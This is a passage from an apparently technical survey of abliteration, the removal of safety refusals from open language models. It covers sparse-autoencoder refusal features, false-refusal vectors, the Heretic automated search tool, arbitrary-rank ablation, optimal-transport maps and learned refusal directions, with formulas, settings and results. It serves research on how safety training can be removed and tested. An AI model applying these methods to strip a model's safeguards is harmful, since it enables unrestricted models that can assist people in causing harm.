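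They conclude that refusal has a core of features that all categories share, plus a long tail that gives each category its style. In the three Gemma layers they examined, between 878 and 893 of the 1,000 highest-ranked features were the same in all eleven categories.

This overlap may be exaggerated. Only a few features are active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that were almost never active on either set. Those features all score close to zero. If the ranking breaks ties in the same order each time, they will appear on every category's list.

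Among the ten highest-ranked features, seven recurred across categories, while others were specific to one, such as features for harassment under hate speech and for audio transcription under unsupported requests. GPT-4 labelled the features from the prompts that activated them most, and its labels depended heavily on which prompts it was given. It labelled one shared feature as requests for malware and private information when given crime prompts, but as requests to translate or transcribe attached media when given unsupported requests. The feature may respond to something these prompts have in common, perhaps that the model is about to decline. If so, the labels alone aren't enough to decide which features to remove.

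### Testing which features cause refusal

Yeo and colleagues selected features by both their correlation with refusal and their effects. In each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took the ten features closest to the difference-in-means direction, then estimated how much each contributed to the model's choice of first word.

Their method, attribution patching, compares the normal run with one in which the refusal direction has been removed:

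effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to z_j) × (z_j without refusal − z_j normally)

Here m is the probability of the first word of the compliant reply minus that of "I", which opens a typical refusal. Suppose a feature's strength falls from 4 to 1 when the direction is removed, and each unit of strength lowers m by 0.05. The estimated effect is −0.05 × (1 − 4) = 0.15, a shift towards compliance. Yeo and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between the two runs, because it can vary between them. They kept the 20 features with the largest effects.

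To test these features over a whole reply, they multiplied the feature strengths by a negative number (−3 on Gemma and −1 on Llama), which reverses the features instead of deleting them. An automatic judge assessed whether the replies were harmful. The selected features worked better than those chosen by attribution alone, which often picked irrelevant concepts such as creativity or programming syntax. Choosing features only by similarity to the refusal direction worked on Llama but not on Gemma.

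The researchers treated removal of the refusal direction as the upper bound that their features were trying to approximate. They also chose the features separately for each prompt on which they tested them, because they wanted to explain refusal, not to build an edit that generalises. Their comparison of side effects is still the most direct evidence on whether features are a cleaner target:

| Measure | Gemma: original | Direction removed | Features reversed | Llama: original | Direction removed | Features reversed |
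|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on general text | 2.852 | 2.944 | 2.891 | 1.840 | 1.869 | 1.960 |
| Loss on replies to harmless instructions | 0.291 | 0.337 | 0.310 | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.224 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 62.2% | 59.8% | 60.1% | 83.7% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| Science questions | 73.7% | 69.4% | 72.9% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 77.6% |

On Gemma, reversing features did less damage than removing the direction on all four measures. On Llama, it did more on all four, though the difference in mathematics is negligible. The comparison also doesn't control for how much refusal each intervention removed. An intervention that removes less refusal would tend to do less damage, so the Gemma result alone doesn't show that the features are a better target.

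### From harm to refusal

Like Zhao and colleagues, Yeo and colleagues concluded that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. They also tested whether one drives the other. They selected features for seven categories of harm and separated those common to all seven from the rest. The common features, 7 on Gemma and 10 on Llama, controlled refusal better than the category-specific ones, even within a single category, so the researchers called the common ones refusal features and the others harm features.

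Reversing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama. Random features, from a set 100 times as large, reduced it by 5% and 19%. The probability of opening with "I" also fell much more than in the random control. This is good evidence that harm features contribute to refusal, but about half of the refusal activity remained after the reversal. Some of it may come from harm features that the small selection missed.

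Jailbreaks also suppressed these features. When a disguised harmful request succeeded, refusal features were 73% less active on Gemma than for the plain version, and 40% less active on Llama. When the disguise failed, the reductions were 18% and 10%. In the successful cases, harm features were 49% less active on Gemma but only 10% less active on Llama. So Llama could still represent a request as harmful while failing to refuse it, which is roughly the result a clean abliteration should produce.

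Removing the active refusal features may not be enough, though. According to Joad and colleagues, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* reports that some refusal features stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. An edit based only on the features active in the original model would miss them.

### Amplifying a single feature

The earliest of these feature studies tried to strengthen refusal. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They recorded fewer than 100 features that were active in its refusal of one harmful request, and raised them one at a time to see which increased refusals elsewhere. They then fixed the best one at a high strength on every prompt:

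| Feature strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The feature generalised well beyond the request that had revealed it. It also reduced the success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks from 55.9% to 32.6% at the higher strength. But the model did much worse on test questions. It got more wrong in every subject area, and on multiple-choice questions it became much more likely to pick option C. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers, so refusals did not explain the drop.

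They repeated the experiment with a feature that made the model bring up Western philosophy, and some scores fell even further, so the damage isn't specific to refusal. Llama 3.1 8B also lost general ability when they amplified a refusal feature in it.

Removing the same feature may be less harmful than fixing it at 12, which forces it into every token, including those where it would normally be inactive. Setting it to zero changes only the tokens where it was active. The experiment still shows that a feature with a narrow-looking label can have broad effects, so an abliteration method that targets features needs tests of general ability.

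### Removing only false refusals

Finer targets can also be used to stop a model from refusing harmless requests while it continues to refuse harmful ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, did this without an autoencoder. They computed a false-refusal vector w by taking the mean activation on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, and subtracting the mean activation on ordinary harmless prompts.

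Removing w directly also weakened the refusal of harmful requests, because the two kinds of refusal overlap. They therefore subtracted the part of w that lies along the ordinary refusal direction v, scaled to length one:

w' = w − λ v vᵀ w

With λ = 1, this is the subtraction used in projected abliteration, but it protects the refusal direction instead of the harmless mean. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it made a large difference:

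| Direction removed | Complied with harmful prompts | Complied with harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary refusal direction | 93.0% | 100% |
| False-refusal vector | 46.1% | 100% |
| False-refusal vector after subtraction | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Across five Llama and Gemma models, the corrected vector raised compliance on this type of harmless prompt by 13 to 51 percentage points. Compliance with harmful requests changed by less than 4 points, and knowledge and reasoning scores fell by about one point at most. The improvement didn't always carry over to other tests of false refusal. On a harder selection from XSTest, Llama 2's compliance rose from 13.6% to 42.4%, but Gemma's rose only from 56.1% to 57.6%.

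With λ below 1, the edit also removes some of the shared component. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 refused at λ = 1. At λ = 0.8, it agreed to help but warned that removing the heads could harm the fish's health. At λ = 0.6, it gave instructions.

Joad and colleagues found further evidence that false refusal is partly distinct. In Gemma, a direction computed from harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction. The false-refusal direction was less stable across samples than the usual one, which may have lowered the similarity.

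This is the clearest success for a finer target, but the edit leaves most of the refusal mechanism in place, whereas abliteration is meant to remove it. That is partly why the edit does so little other damage, and its success doesn't imply that removing the protected part would have equally few side effects.

### The Jacobian-space direction

Another approach starts from the words a model is disposed to produce. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described the research behind it in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The underlying tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the model's later output. Let J be the matrix of these effects, averaged over many contexts, and let w_q be the vector that the model uses to score the token q at the end. The direction for that token is

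j_q = Jᵀ w_q

Suppose w_q is (1, 1), so the two coordinates count equally in the final score. If a change along the first coordinate doubles by the time it reaches the output, and a change along the second shrinks to a tenth of its size, then j_q is (2, 0.1). At this earlier layer, the first coordinate therefore has 20 times as much influence on the score as the second.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) writes the same direction in terms of the singular value decomposition of J. Each j_q is a weighted sum of the channels through which activations affect later layers. A channel's weight depends on its strength and on how closely its output matches the token. J-space consists of the activations that are approximately a non-negative weighted sum of a few of these token directions.

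The refusal version builds a direction from the lens and the vectors for words typical of refusals, then maps it back to the residual stream. This is meant to keep only the part of the refusal signal that later layers use. However, Young notes that it removes little refusal by the developers' own measurements.

The effect may be weak because a direction that predicts words like "sorry" does not necessarily control the earlier computation that leads to refusal. The lens also averages over many contexts, so it can miss effects that occur only on harmful prompts.

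### From run-time steering to weight edits

All the sparse autoencoder interventions described here act on activations while the model runs. Removing an ordinary refusal direction at run time is equivalent to editing the weights, and the same equivalence lets Wang, Hu and colleagues store their correction in the weights. The equivalence doesn't hold for sparse features, because the encoder computes for each token whether a feature is active.

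Suppose a refusal feature has the direction (1, 0), and a feature for medical terms has the direction (0.6, 0.8). On a harmless medical prompt, only the medical feature is active, with strength 5, so the activation is (3, 4). Setting the refusal feature to zero changes nothing because it is already zero, but editing the weights to remove the direction (1, 0) changes the activation to (0, 4), which damages the medical feature. This problem is hard to avoid because an autoencoder has many more features than the residual stream has coordinates, so their directions have to overlap.

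A weight edit therefore loses much of the selectivity that makes sparse features attractive. It can still use a feature's direction, or the average of several, in place of the difference in means. Joad and colleagues computed such averages but used them only to add refusal. They deleted features through the autoencoder at run time. Yeo and colleagues' reversal of 20 features also depends on the encoder, so its small side effects on Gemma might be larger if the change were made in the weights.

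None of these autoencoder studies compares a feature-based weight edit with projected abliteration or MPOA at the same level of residual refusal. Young came closer to such a test with the J-space direction, writing it into the weights of two small Qwen models under the same search budget and limit on first-token KL divergence as the other methods. For sparse features, the best evidence of cleaner removal is Yeo and colleagues' run-time result on one small Gemma model, but their result on Llama suggests the opposite.

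## Heretic: automated search over the strength of the edit

Anyone applying the weight edits described so far has to choose where in the model to measure the refusal direction, which layers to edit and how much of the direction to remove from each. People used to do this by hand, picking settings, editing the model, reading its replies and trying again. This was slow because the settings interact. In Lai's edits of Gemma 3, for example, the outcome depended on both the choice of directions and the number of layers edited. Hand tuning also makes methods hard to compare, since one may do better only because someone spent longer tuning it.

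Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer who had disputed Lai's argument for projection, released Heretic in 2025 to automate the choice of settings. The program computes a difference in means for every layer. It then edits the model with one set of settings after another, scores each result and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Each edit removes a direction from the attention and MLP matrices, as in ordinary abliteration.

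Weidmann's published measurements of the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, suggest why trial and error is necessary. The distance between the harmful and harmless means is 0.7% of the harmless mean's length in the first layer and 46% in the last. The last layer looks like the best source for a refusal direction by that measure, but the silhouette score, which measures how much closer activations lie to their own group than to the other, peaks in a middle layer. Neither measure shows whether removing the direction would stop refusals.

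### What the search can vary

Heretic varies λ, the fraction removed, from layer to layer, with a peak at some depth and a decline on both sides. Four numbers define this profile: the highest λ, the depth at which it occurs, the lowest λ, and the distance over which λ falls from the highest value to the lowest. For example, if λ falls linearly from 1 to 0.2 over four layers, the edit removes 0.6 of the component two layers from the peak and 0.2 four layers from it.

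A varying profile is useful because the same removal damages the model more in some layers than in others. A search can put most of the edit in the layers where it suppresses refusal with little damage, without anyone having to know in advance which layers those are.

Heretic uses separate profiles for the attention and MLP matrices. Weidmann reports that editing the MLPs tends to do more damage, but gives no figures. If the two shared a profile, limiting the damage from MLP edits would also mean editing attention less strongly.

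The search also chooses the direction. It can remove each layer's own difference in means from that layer, or use one direction for the whole model. A single direction can lie between those of two neighbouring layers. If one layer's direction is (1, 0) and the next layer's is (0, 1), a point 30% of the way between them is (0.7, 0.3), which becomes about (0.92, 0.39) after scaling to length one. Weidmann says that this "unlocks a vast space of additional directions" and often leads to a better one than any single layer provides. There are infinitely many candidates, but they all lie on a path that runs from each layer's direction to the next, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search could move through every dimension of the residual stream.

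Two profiles and a direction have about nine settings in total. Trying five values of each in every combination would take 5⁹, or nearly two million, trials. Young ran 100-trial searches on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters. With direction-based methods, the median search took 18 minutes on one data-centre processor. At that rate, trying every combination would take about eight months.

### How the search proposes a trial

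Heretic chooses its trials more carefully by using the tree-structured Parzen estimator, an algorithm that Bergstra and colleagues introduced in 2011 and that Watanabe (2023) explains step by step in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*. The search begins with random settings. Once it has some results, it divides the trials into a small group with the best scores and a larger group with the rest. For each group it estimates a probability density, which is high where that group's settings are common. It uses a Parzen estimator for this, which places a small bell curve around each trial's settings and adds the curves together.

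Call the two densities p_good and p_bad. The algorithm draws a number of candidate settings x from p_good and tries the one with the highest ratio

p_good(x) / p_bad(x)

Computing the ratio doesn't require running the language model, so the algorithm can compare many candidates before it runs one real trial. It then adds the new result, divides the trials again and repeats.

Suppose there is only one setting, the strength of the edit, and that the search has run 20 trials and labelled the best four as good. Counting trials in three bands gives a crude version of the two densities:

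| Strength | Good trials | Other trials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 16 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 16 | 3 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 1 of 4 | 8 of 16 | 0.5 |

The next trial would come from the middle band. Dividing by p_bad matters because the search may have sampled a region often with little success. The ratio also ranks settings by their chance of being in the good group. In the middle band, 3 of the 7 trials so far (43%) were good, compared with 1 of 9 (11%) in the highest band.

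In the real algorithm, the lowest band would not score exactly zero, because each density includes a broad background term that keeps unexplored settings possible, but the search still favours regions that have already worked. Watanabe explains that the search tends to stay local because the ratio reflects how likely an improvement is but not how large. On one standard test problem, the search took about 500 trials to find the best region with one rule for setting the size of the good group, and about 100 with a rule that encouraged more exploration. Language models are a very different problem, but a search of 100 trials could plausibly stop at a decent edit and miss a much better one.

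"Tree-structured" means that some settings matter only when another setting has a certain value. Heretic's choice of direction works this way, since a position between layers matters only if the whole model shares one direction.

It isn't clear how much the estimator adds to random guessing. The first 30 trials in Young's searches were random, and when Young applied MPOA to Qwen3.8-27B, none of the 70 guided trials that followed beat the best of them. Guided trials may have helped a great deal in other searches, but Weidmann's published figures compare finished edits, so they don't separate the estimator's contribution from the effect of trying many settings.

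### Two scores

Each trial gets two scores, and the search tries to lower both. The first is the number of refusals on 100 harmful prompts. In the version Young used, the program generates up to 100 tokens of each reply and counts it as a refusal if it contains any of 33 stock phrases. The second is the first-token KL divergence from the original model, averaged over 100 harmless prompts.

Both scores are crude, largely because each search has to compute them so many times. Generating 100 replies of 100 tokens takes at most 10,000 tokens per trial, and measuring the divergence takes even less computation. Young's final evaluation used 972 harmful prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens, so it could take nearly 50 times as many tokens, plus the computation needed for an automatic judge to assess the replies.

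An automated search will exploit gaps in a simple score. If an edit makes a model dodge the question in unusual words, the reply counts as a success under the phrase count, and the estimator proposes more edits like it. Someone tuning by hand and reading the replies would probably notice. Young found that phrase counts and an automatic judge often disagreed about individual edited models. The search can also favour edits whose damage appears only after the first token.

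Arditi and colleagues required that adding a refusal direction induce refusal. Neither score measures this, so the direction the search selects may not meet the requirement. This matters little to someone who only wants to remove refusals, but it makes a successful search weak evidence about how the model represents refusal.

### Trading refusals against divergence

With two scores there is usually no single best trial. Consider four:

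| Trial | Refusals out of 100 | First-token KL |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.03 |
| B | 6 | 0.09 |
| C | 8 | 0.12 |
| D | 3 | 0.25 |

B dominates C because it has both fewer refusals and a lower divergence, so there is no reason to prefer C. Among the other three trials, any with fewer refusals than another also has a higher divergence, so none dominates another. The trials that no other trial dominates form the Pareto front.

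Adding the scores together would produce a single winner, but it requires deciding how much divergence equals one refusal. If 0.01 nats equals one refusal, the totals for A, B and D are 23, 15 and 28, so B has the lowest and best total. If 0.1 nats does, they are 20.3, 6.9 and 5.5, so D is best. C is worse than B under any weighting. Nobody has a principled way to set the weighting, so the search reports the front and leaves the choice among its candidates until the end.

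Splitting trials into good and bad requires ranking them, so this step also has to change when there are several objectives. Multi-objective versions of the estimator rank trials mainly by dominance, starting with the Pareto front.

To choose from the front, Young set a limit of 0.1 on the divergence and took the trial with the fewest refusals within that limit. Here the limit excludes C and D, and B has fewer refusals than A. The choice would have been A with a limit of 0.05 and D with a limit of 0.3. The same search can therefore yield a model that refuses 20% of the prompts or 3%, depending on the limit set in advance.

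In this example the limit binds, meaning that a trial above it had fewer refusals than the selected one. This happened in 15 of the 24 direction-based searches on Young's larger models. In the other nine, accepting more damage would not have reduced refusals further, at least within 100 trials.

Automated search also can't fix an edit that doesn't work at any setting. It tunes the edit's strength and position, but it depends on the differences in means being useful. On Gemma-4-31B, where the difference-in-means edit failed, every trial in Young's search with a divergence below 3, which is thirty times the limit, still produced at least 98 refusals out of 100.

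### The comparison with hand-made edits

Weidmann's main evidence for the tool is a comparison on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the model that Lai also used. Heretic ran without human guidance, and Weidmann set its result beside two abliterated versions that other people had tuned by hand:

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Refusals out of 100 | First-token KL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 0 |
| Hand-made edit by Maxime Labonne | 3 | 1.04 |
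| Second hand-made edit | 3 | 0.45 |
| Heretic | 3 | 0.16 |

The gap in divergence is large. If the original model had only two possible first tokens for a prompt and gave one of them a probability of 0.9, a divergence of 0.16 could mean that this probability had fallen to 0.66. A divergence of 0.45 could mean a probability of 0.45, and a divergence of 1.04 a probability of about 0.23. In the last case, the model would usually start its answer differently. Labonne had also varied the strength across layers, so a flexible profile doesn't guarantee a low divergence.

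However, the comparison scores Heretic on the two quantities that its search minimises, stock refusal phrases and first-token divergence. The people who made the other edits may have had other aims, such as good long answers. The refusal counts also come from Heretic's built-in evaluation, which uses the same harmful prompts that guide the search. A fair test would use new prompts and measure whether the models could still reason, write code and follow instructions.

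The identical refusal counts are also weak evidence that the three models refuse equally often. With 3 refusals in 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 8.5%, so one model could refuse several times as often as another. Heretic had the lowest divergence of the three, but 0.16 is still above the limit that Young later used, which would have excluded it.

Weidmann acknowledges that automated measurements "never tell the whole story" and cites favourable comments from users. Those comments suggest that the edited models can write coherent answers, which first-token divergence can't establish, but satisfied users aren't a representative sample. The comparison supports the narrower claim that an unattended program can match skilled people on refusal counts while changing the first token less.

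### Why the winner looks better than it is

When a search picks the best of many noisy scores, the winning score is partly luck. Suppose a search tries 50 edits, each of which would leave exactly 10% of refusals in place if tested on unlimited prompts. On a sample of 100 prompts, each edit's refusal count would typically differ from the expected 10 by about 3. If the counts varied independently, there would be a 70% chance that the lowest of the 50 was 4 or less, which is under half the expected count even though all the edits are equally good.

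The real effect is probably smaller than this, because every trial uses the same prompts and similar edits tend to fail on the same ones. But the example leaves out that the search uses each score to propose new trials, which makes the problem worse because it can gradually fit the settings to the peculiarities of these 100 prompts. Divergence has the same problem, since a trial just under the limit on one set of harmless prompts may exceed it on another.

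Young tested the selected models on prompts that the search had not used. For each model and random seed (the number that fixes a search's random choices), Young checked whether the method with the fewest refusals during the search also had the fewest on the new prompts. It did in 7 of 12 cases. Guessing would have been right about three times, so the search scores are informative, but relying on them would often have meant picking the wrong method. Besides luck in selection, the mismatches reflect different prompt collections and the use of an automatic judge instead of the phrase count. Across 42 edited models, the two measures of refusal had a rank correlation of 0.77.

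Repeating a search can also produce a different model. Young repeated ten searches on two small Qwen models with a new seed, and the refusal rate on the new prompts changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. Both runs used the same 972 test prompts, so most of the change reflects real differences between the edits the searches selected. A 10-point difference between two methods could therefore easily be chance if each was searched only once. Larger differences are less likely to be chance, and in this experiment the choice of method still explained most of the variation in refusal within each model.

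More test prompts would reduce the noise in each score. At a true refusal rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 points with 100 prompts and about 1 point with 972. A search could still settle in a mediocre region, and the remedy for that is to run it again from a different start. Watanabe recommends several independent runs when the budget allows. But choosing among those runs by their scores on the original 100 prompts would bring back the same bias, so the final comparison needs prompts that none of the searches has used.

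The bias matters to anyone who uses the winning score to measure how good a method is or how well a model's safety training resists removal. Someone who only wants a model that refuses less can mostly ignore it.

### Less skill required

Abliteration already took little compute, but it used to require someone who could choose a direction, decide where to apply it and recognise a damaged model. Weidmann writes that Heretic "does not require an understanding of transformer internals" and that anyone who can run a command-line program can use it. Weidmann reports that processing an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 45 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

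Automated search weakens a safeguard that Casper and colleagues considered realistic, making tampering onerous. The effect on popular models is smaller than one might expect, because most people who want an unrestricted version could already download one that a skilled person had published. Automation makes more difference for models that no expert has bothered to edit, such as new releases, obscure models or a company's own variant. It also removes some of the protection a model had when the usual settings failed on it, because the program tries others without the user having to work out why.

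An early version of Heretic's documentation lists hybrid models, newer models that combine standard attention with other designs, as unsupported. The documentation for version 1.3.0 says that some of them now work, including Qwen3.5.

The same documentation says that people have created and published "well over 3000 models" with the tool, up from "well over 1,000" in the earlier version. The higher figure dates from between February 2026, when Qwen3.5 appeared, and November 2026, when Young published results from Heretic 2.0. This is the developer's own count, may include many versions of the same original model, and doesn't measure how many people use them. Young looked at edits made with any tool and found that, by November 2026, other people had already published versions without refusal for nine of the ten original models in the study.

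Automated search is also useful in safety testing. When researchers tune attacks by hand, a model may seem robust because the attacker gave up early. Young used automated search to give every model the same number of trials and the same limit on divergence. Such a test can still underestimate what an attacker would achieve with more trials or a looser limit. It also becomes outdated when the tool changes, and Heretic 2.0 has already replaced direction-based editing as its default with a method that doesn't estimate a refusal direction.

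## Arbitrary-rank ablation: fitting the edit without a refusal direction

Heretic's new default is arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which Weidmann introduced in 2026. ARA compares what a weight matrix writes to the residual stream on harmful and harmless prompts, then fits a change to the matrix that makes its outputs on harmful prompts resemble its outputs on harmless ones. Unlike the edits described so far, ARA does not first find directions to remove.

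### The objective

ARA edits the same attention and MLP matrices as ordinary abliteration. For each one, it records the inputs and outputs at the last token of several hundred harmful and harmless prompts. It then adds a low-rank update:

W' = W + BA

B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. By default the update can have a rank of up to 50, whereas removing a single direction is a rank-one change. Young gives the loss that the update has to minimise:

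L = w_p ‖Ỹ_g − Y_g‖² + w_s [ d_k(Ỹ_b, Y_g) − w_o d_k(Ỹ_b, Y_b) ]

Y_g and Y_b are the matrix's original outputs on harmless and harmful prompts, and the versions with a tilde are its outputs after the edit. The function d_k is the average distance from an output to its k nearest neighbours in the other set. The constants w_p, w_s and w_o weight the terms.

The first term penalises any change to the outputs on harmless prompts. Like a null-space constraint, it applies to each of those prompts and not only to their average, but it lets ARA make a small change on harmless prompts when this allows a large one on harmful prompts.

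The second term moves each harmful output towards the harmless outputs closest to it. A harmful output about software can therefore move towards harmless outputs about software, if there are any, instead of towards the average of all harmless outputs.

The third term has a minus sign, so it rewards distance from the original harmful outputs. Suppose a matrix has a single output coordinate, with harmless outputs at −1 and 1 and harmful ones at 4 and 6. With k = 2 and w_o = 0.5, the bracket has these values for a harmful prompt's new output:

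| New output | Distance to harmless outputs | Distance to old harmful outputs | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| −2 | 2 | 7 | −1.5 |

The second term alone would have the same value at 1, 0 and −1. The third term makes −1 the best of the three, on the far side of the harmless outputs. If w_o were above 1, the third term would outweigh the second, and the output would move past −1 until another part of the loss stopped it.

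The loss also includes a form of norm preservation, because it rescales each row of the edited matrix to its original length before computing the new outputs. But the finished model uses the update without this rescaling. If the update shortens a row from 5 to 4, the loss is based on an output 25% larger than the one the model will produce.

A standard optimisation algorithm fits each matrix separately, so ARA doesn't need to compute gradients through the whole model, unlike fine-tuning and the search for refusal cones. Heretic's outer search measures refusal, which the loss does not, by trying different constants and ranges of layers and counting the refusals that remain. The extra fitting lengthens the search, which took a median of 81 minutes with ARA on Young's larger models, compared with 18 minutes for the direction-based methods.

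### Freedom from geometry and the risk of overfitting

The loss depends only on outputs, so it makes no assumption about how the model represents refusal. Moving harmful outputs close to harmless ones reduces the difference between them, whether that difference lies along one direction, lies along several, or varies from prompt to prompt. The edit is less flexible than the loss, because each matrix still applies the same linear map to every prompt and the update has a limited rank.

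Young warns that the fit may depend too closely on its prompts. A difference in means averages over many prompts, so it changes little when a few of them change. By contrast, a rank-50 update to a matrix with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs has 512,000 adjustable numbers. Young used 400 harmless prompts, which can constrain the matrix's response in at most 400 of the 5,120 input dimensions. The first term doesn't constrain the other dimensions, so the edit could still worsen responses to harmless prompts unlike those 400. The model might also still refuse unfamiliar kinds of harmful prompts.

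Another gap is that ARA records outputs only at the end of the prompt, so the loss doesn't protect the matrix's outputs while the model generates its answer. The outer search doesn't check these outputs either, because it measures KL divergence only on the first token.

The fit is also sensitive to small numerical differences. When Young refitted four ARA edits on a different processor from the one used in the search, their refusal counts on the 100 search prompts changed by 5 to 9. For edits refitted on the original machine, the counts changed by at most 2.

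### The claim about recent models

Weidmann justifies ARA by arguing that standard abliteration usually works on older models but is "woefully inadequate" for the latest generation. As evidence, Weidmann reports that on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, ARA achieved fewer refusals at a lower first-token divergence than any directional edit.

This evidence comes from a pull request, a proposed change to Heretic's code, which had no outside review, and it covers only one model, which can't establish a trend across generations. Refusal counts in such reports can also be badly wrong. Young cites another Heretic pull request in which phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts, while a judge model found more than 33. Young also tested five pairs of older and newer models and found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove.

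### Optimal transport

Optimal-transport ablation also makes harmful activations resemble harmless ones, but it treats each group as a probability distribution. Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026), in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, look for the map that turns the harmful distribution into the harmless one while moving activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. If both distributions are Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped in every direction, there is an exact formula:

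T(x) = Ax + b, with b = ν − Aμ

A = Σ_b^(−1/2) (Σ_b^(1/2) Σ_g Σ_b^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_b^(−1/2)

Here μ and Σ_b are the mean and covariance of the harmful activations, and ν and Σ_g are those of the harmless ones. In one dimension, A is the harmless standard deviation divided by the harmful one. Suppose harmful activations have mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and harmless ones have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Then A = 0.5 and b = −3. A harmful activation of 14, one standard deviation above its mean, moves to 4, one standard deviation above the harmless mean. Directional ablation would instead set every activation to zero.

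But the map also applies to harmless prompts, and in this example it moves their mean from 2 to −2. ARA's first term is meant to prevent this kind of side effect. The transport map also acts on activations while the model runs and includes a constant, so it isn't a weight edit and isn't strictly abliteration.

A few hundred prompts are too few to estimate a covariance in thousands of dimensions. Nanfack and colleagues therefore compute the map along a small number of principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. They compared it with removing the difference in means from every layer. Attack success, in percent, was as follows:

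| Model | Difference in means | Transport, one layer | Transport, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71 | 77 | 80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46 | 79 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 75 | 83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78 | 79 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 79 | 70 or 84 | 84 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 58 | 46 | 76 |

The paper gives two figures for the one-layer result on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. The lower one fits better with a separate test, in which the best single layer reached 67%.

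Nanfack and colleagues report a gain of up to 11% over earlier methods. That figure seems to come from the largest Qwen model, where the one-layer version beat AcT (an earlier transport method that treats each coordinate separately) by about 11 percentage points but did worse than removing the difference in means. The two-layer version beat directional removal on all six models, by 4 to 37 points, but sometimes had side effects. On Qwen 2.5 7B, perplexity on replies to ordinary instructions rose from 6.1 to an average of 24.7, with large differences between runs.

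The number of components matters less than one would expect from the emphasis on whole distributions. On Llama 2 13B, attack success was 81.1% with one component, 82.4% with two and 76.1% with ten. With ten, refusal phrases disappeared, but perplexity on general text rose from 8 in the original model to 45, so many replies were probably incoherent.

Even with one component, the map moves harmful activations to where harmless ones lie, as Marshall and colleagues' affine correction does. Much of the benefit of transport may therefore come from choosing a better destination for the activations, and little from the extra dimensions.

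### Weighted refusal direction optimisation

Weighted refusal direction optimisation keeps the directional edit and learns a better direction. *WRDO* starts with 128 harmful prompts and computes a direction for each by subtracting the harmless mean from its activation and scaling the result to length one. It then combines them:

r(w) = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / ‖Σ wᵢ rᵢ‖

Each prompt has the same weight wᵢ in every layer, though its direction differs between layers. Equal weights give something close to the difference in means. Weights can also be negative, so the combination can cancel what the prompts have in common apart from refusal. Suppose two prompts have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate represents refusal and the second represents topic. After scaling to unit length, equal weights give (0.71, 0.71), while weights of 2 and −1.5 give (1, 0), which has no topic component.

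To learn the weights, the method edits the model with a candidate direction, has a judge model score the replies to harmful prompts, and adjusts the weights to raise the score. One version uses an evolutionary search. Another uses reinforcement learning and penalises changes to the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, much like ARA's first term. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, making this penalty a thousand times stronger lowered attack success only from 95% to 91%, but raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 38% to 83%, compared with 84% for the unedited model.

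The main results put the learned directions well ahead of other single-direction methods. On Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a judge called WildGuard found 92% attack success with the reinforcement-learning version and 62% with Heretic's directional search. However, training against a judge can exploit that judge's errors. The researchers trained separate directions against three judges and scored each direction with all three:

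| Judge used in training | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 90% | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard | 23% | 88% | 78% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 30% | 91% |

The main results use only the favourable diagonal of this table, where the judge that scores each direction is also the one used to train it. Under the HarmBench classifier, which was not used in training, the lead over Heretic was narrower: 83% against 77% on the Olmo model, and 95% against 87% on Qwen3-8B. These figures are for full removal, and the lead was usually wider at greater strengths.

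A broken model can also produce high attack success at those strengths. With λ = 3 at the peak, an edit turns a component c into −2c instead of removing it. When the researchers applied the ordinary difference in means this strongly to the Qwen3 base model, the judges labelled 80 to 91% of its replies harmful, but it could no longer solve any of the grade-school math problems.

The method still bears on Weidmann's claim, because the researchers also tested gpt-oss-20b. Attack success was 31% with the difference in means, 77% with Heretic's directional search and 93% with a learned direction. The learned edit used λ = 3 and was scored only by WildGuard, so the exact margin is doubtful. But a poor result from the usual direction on this model evidently doesn't mean every rank-one edit will fail.

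### The rank of an edit and the dimensions of refusal

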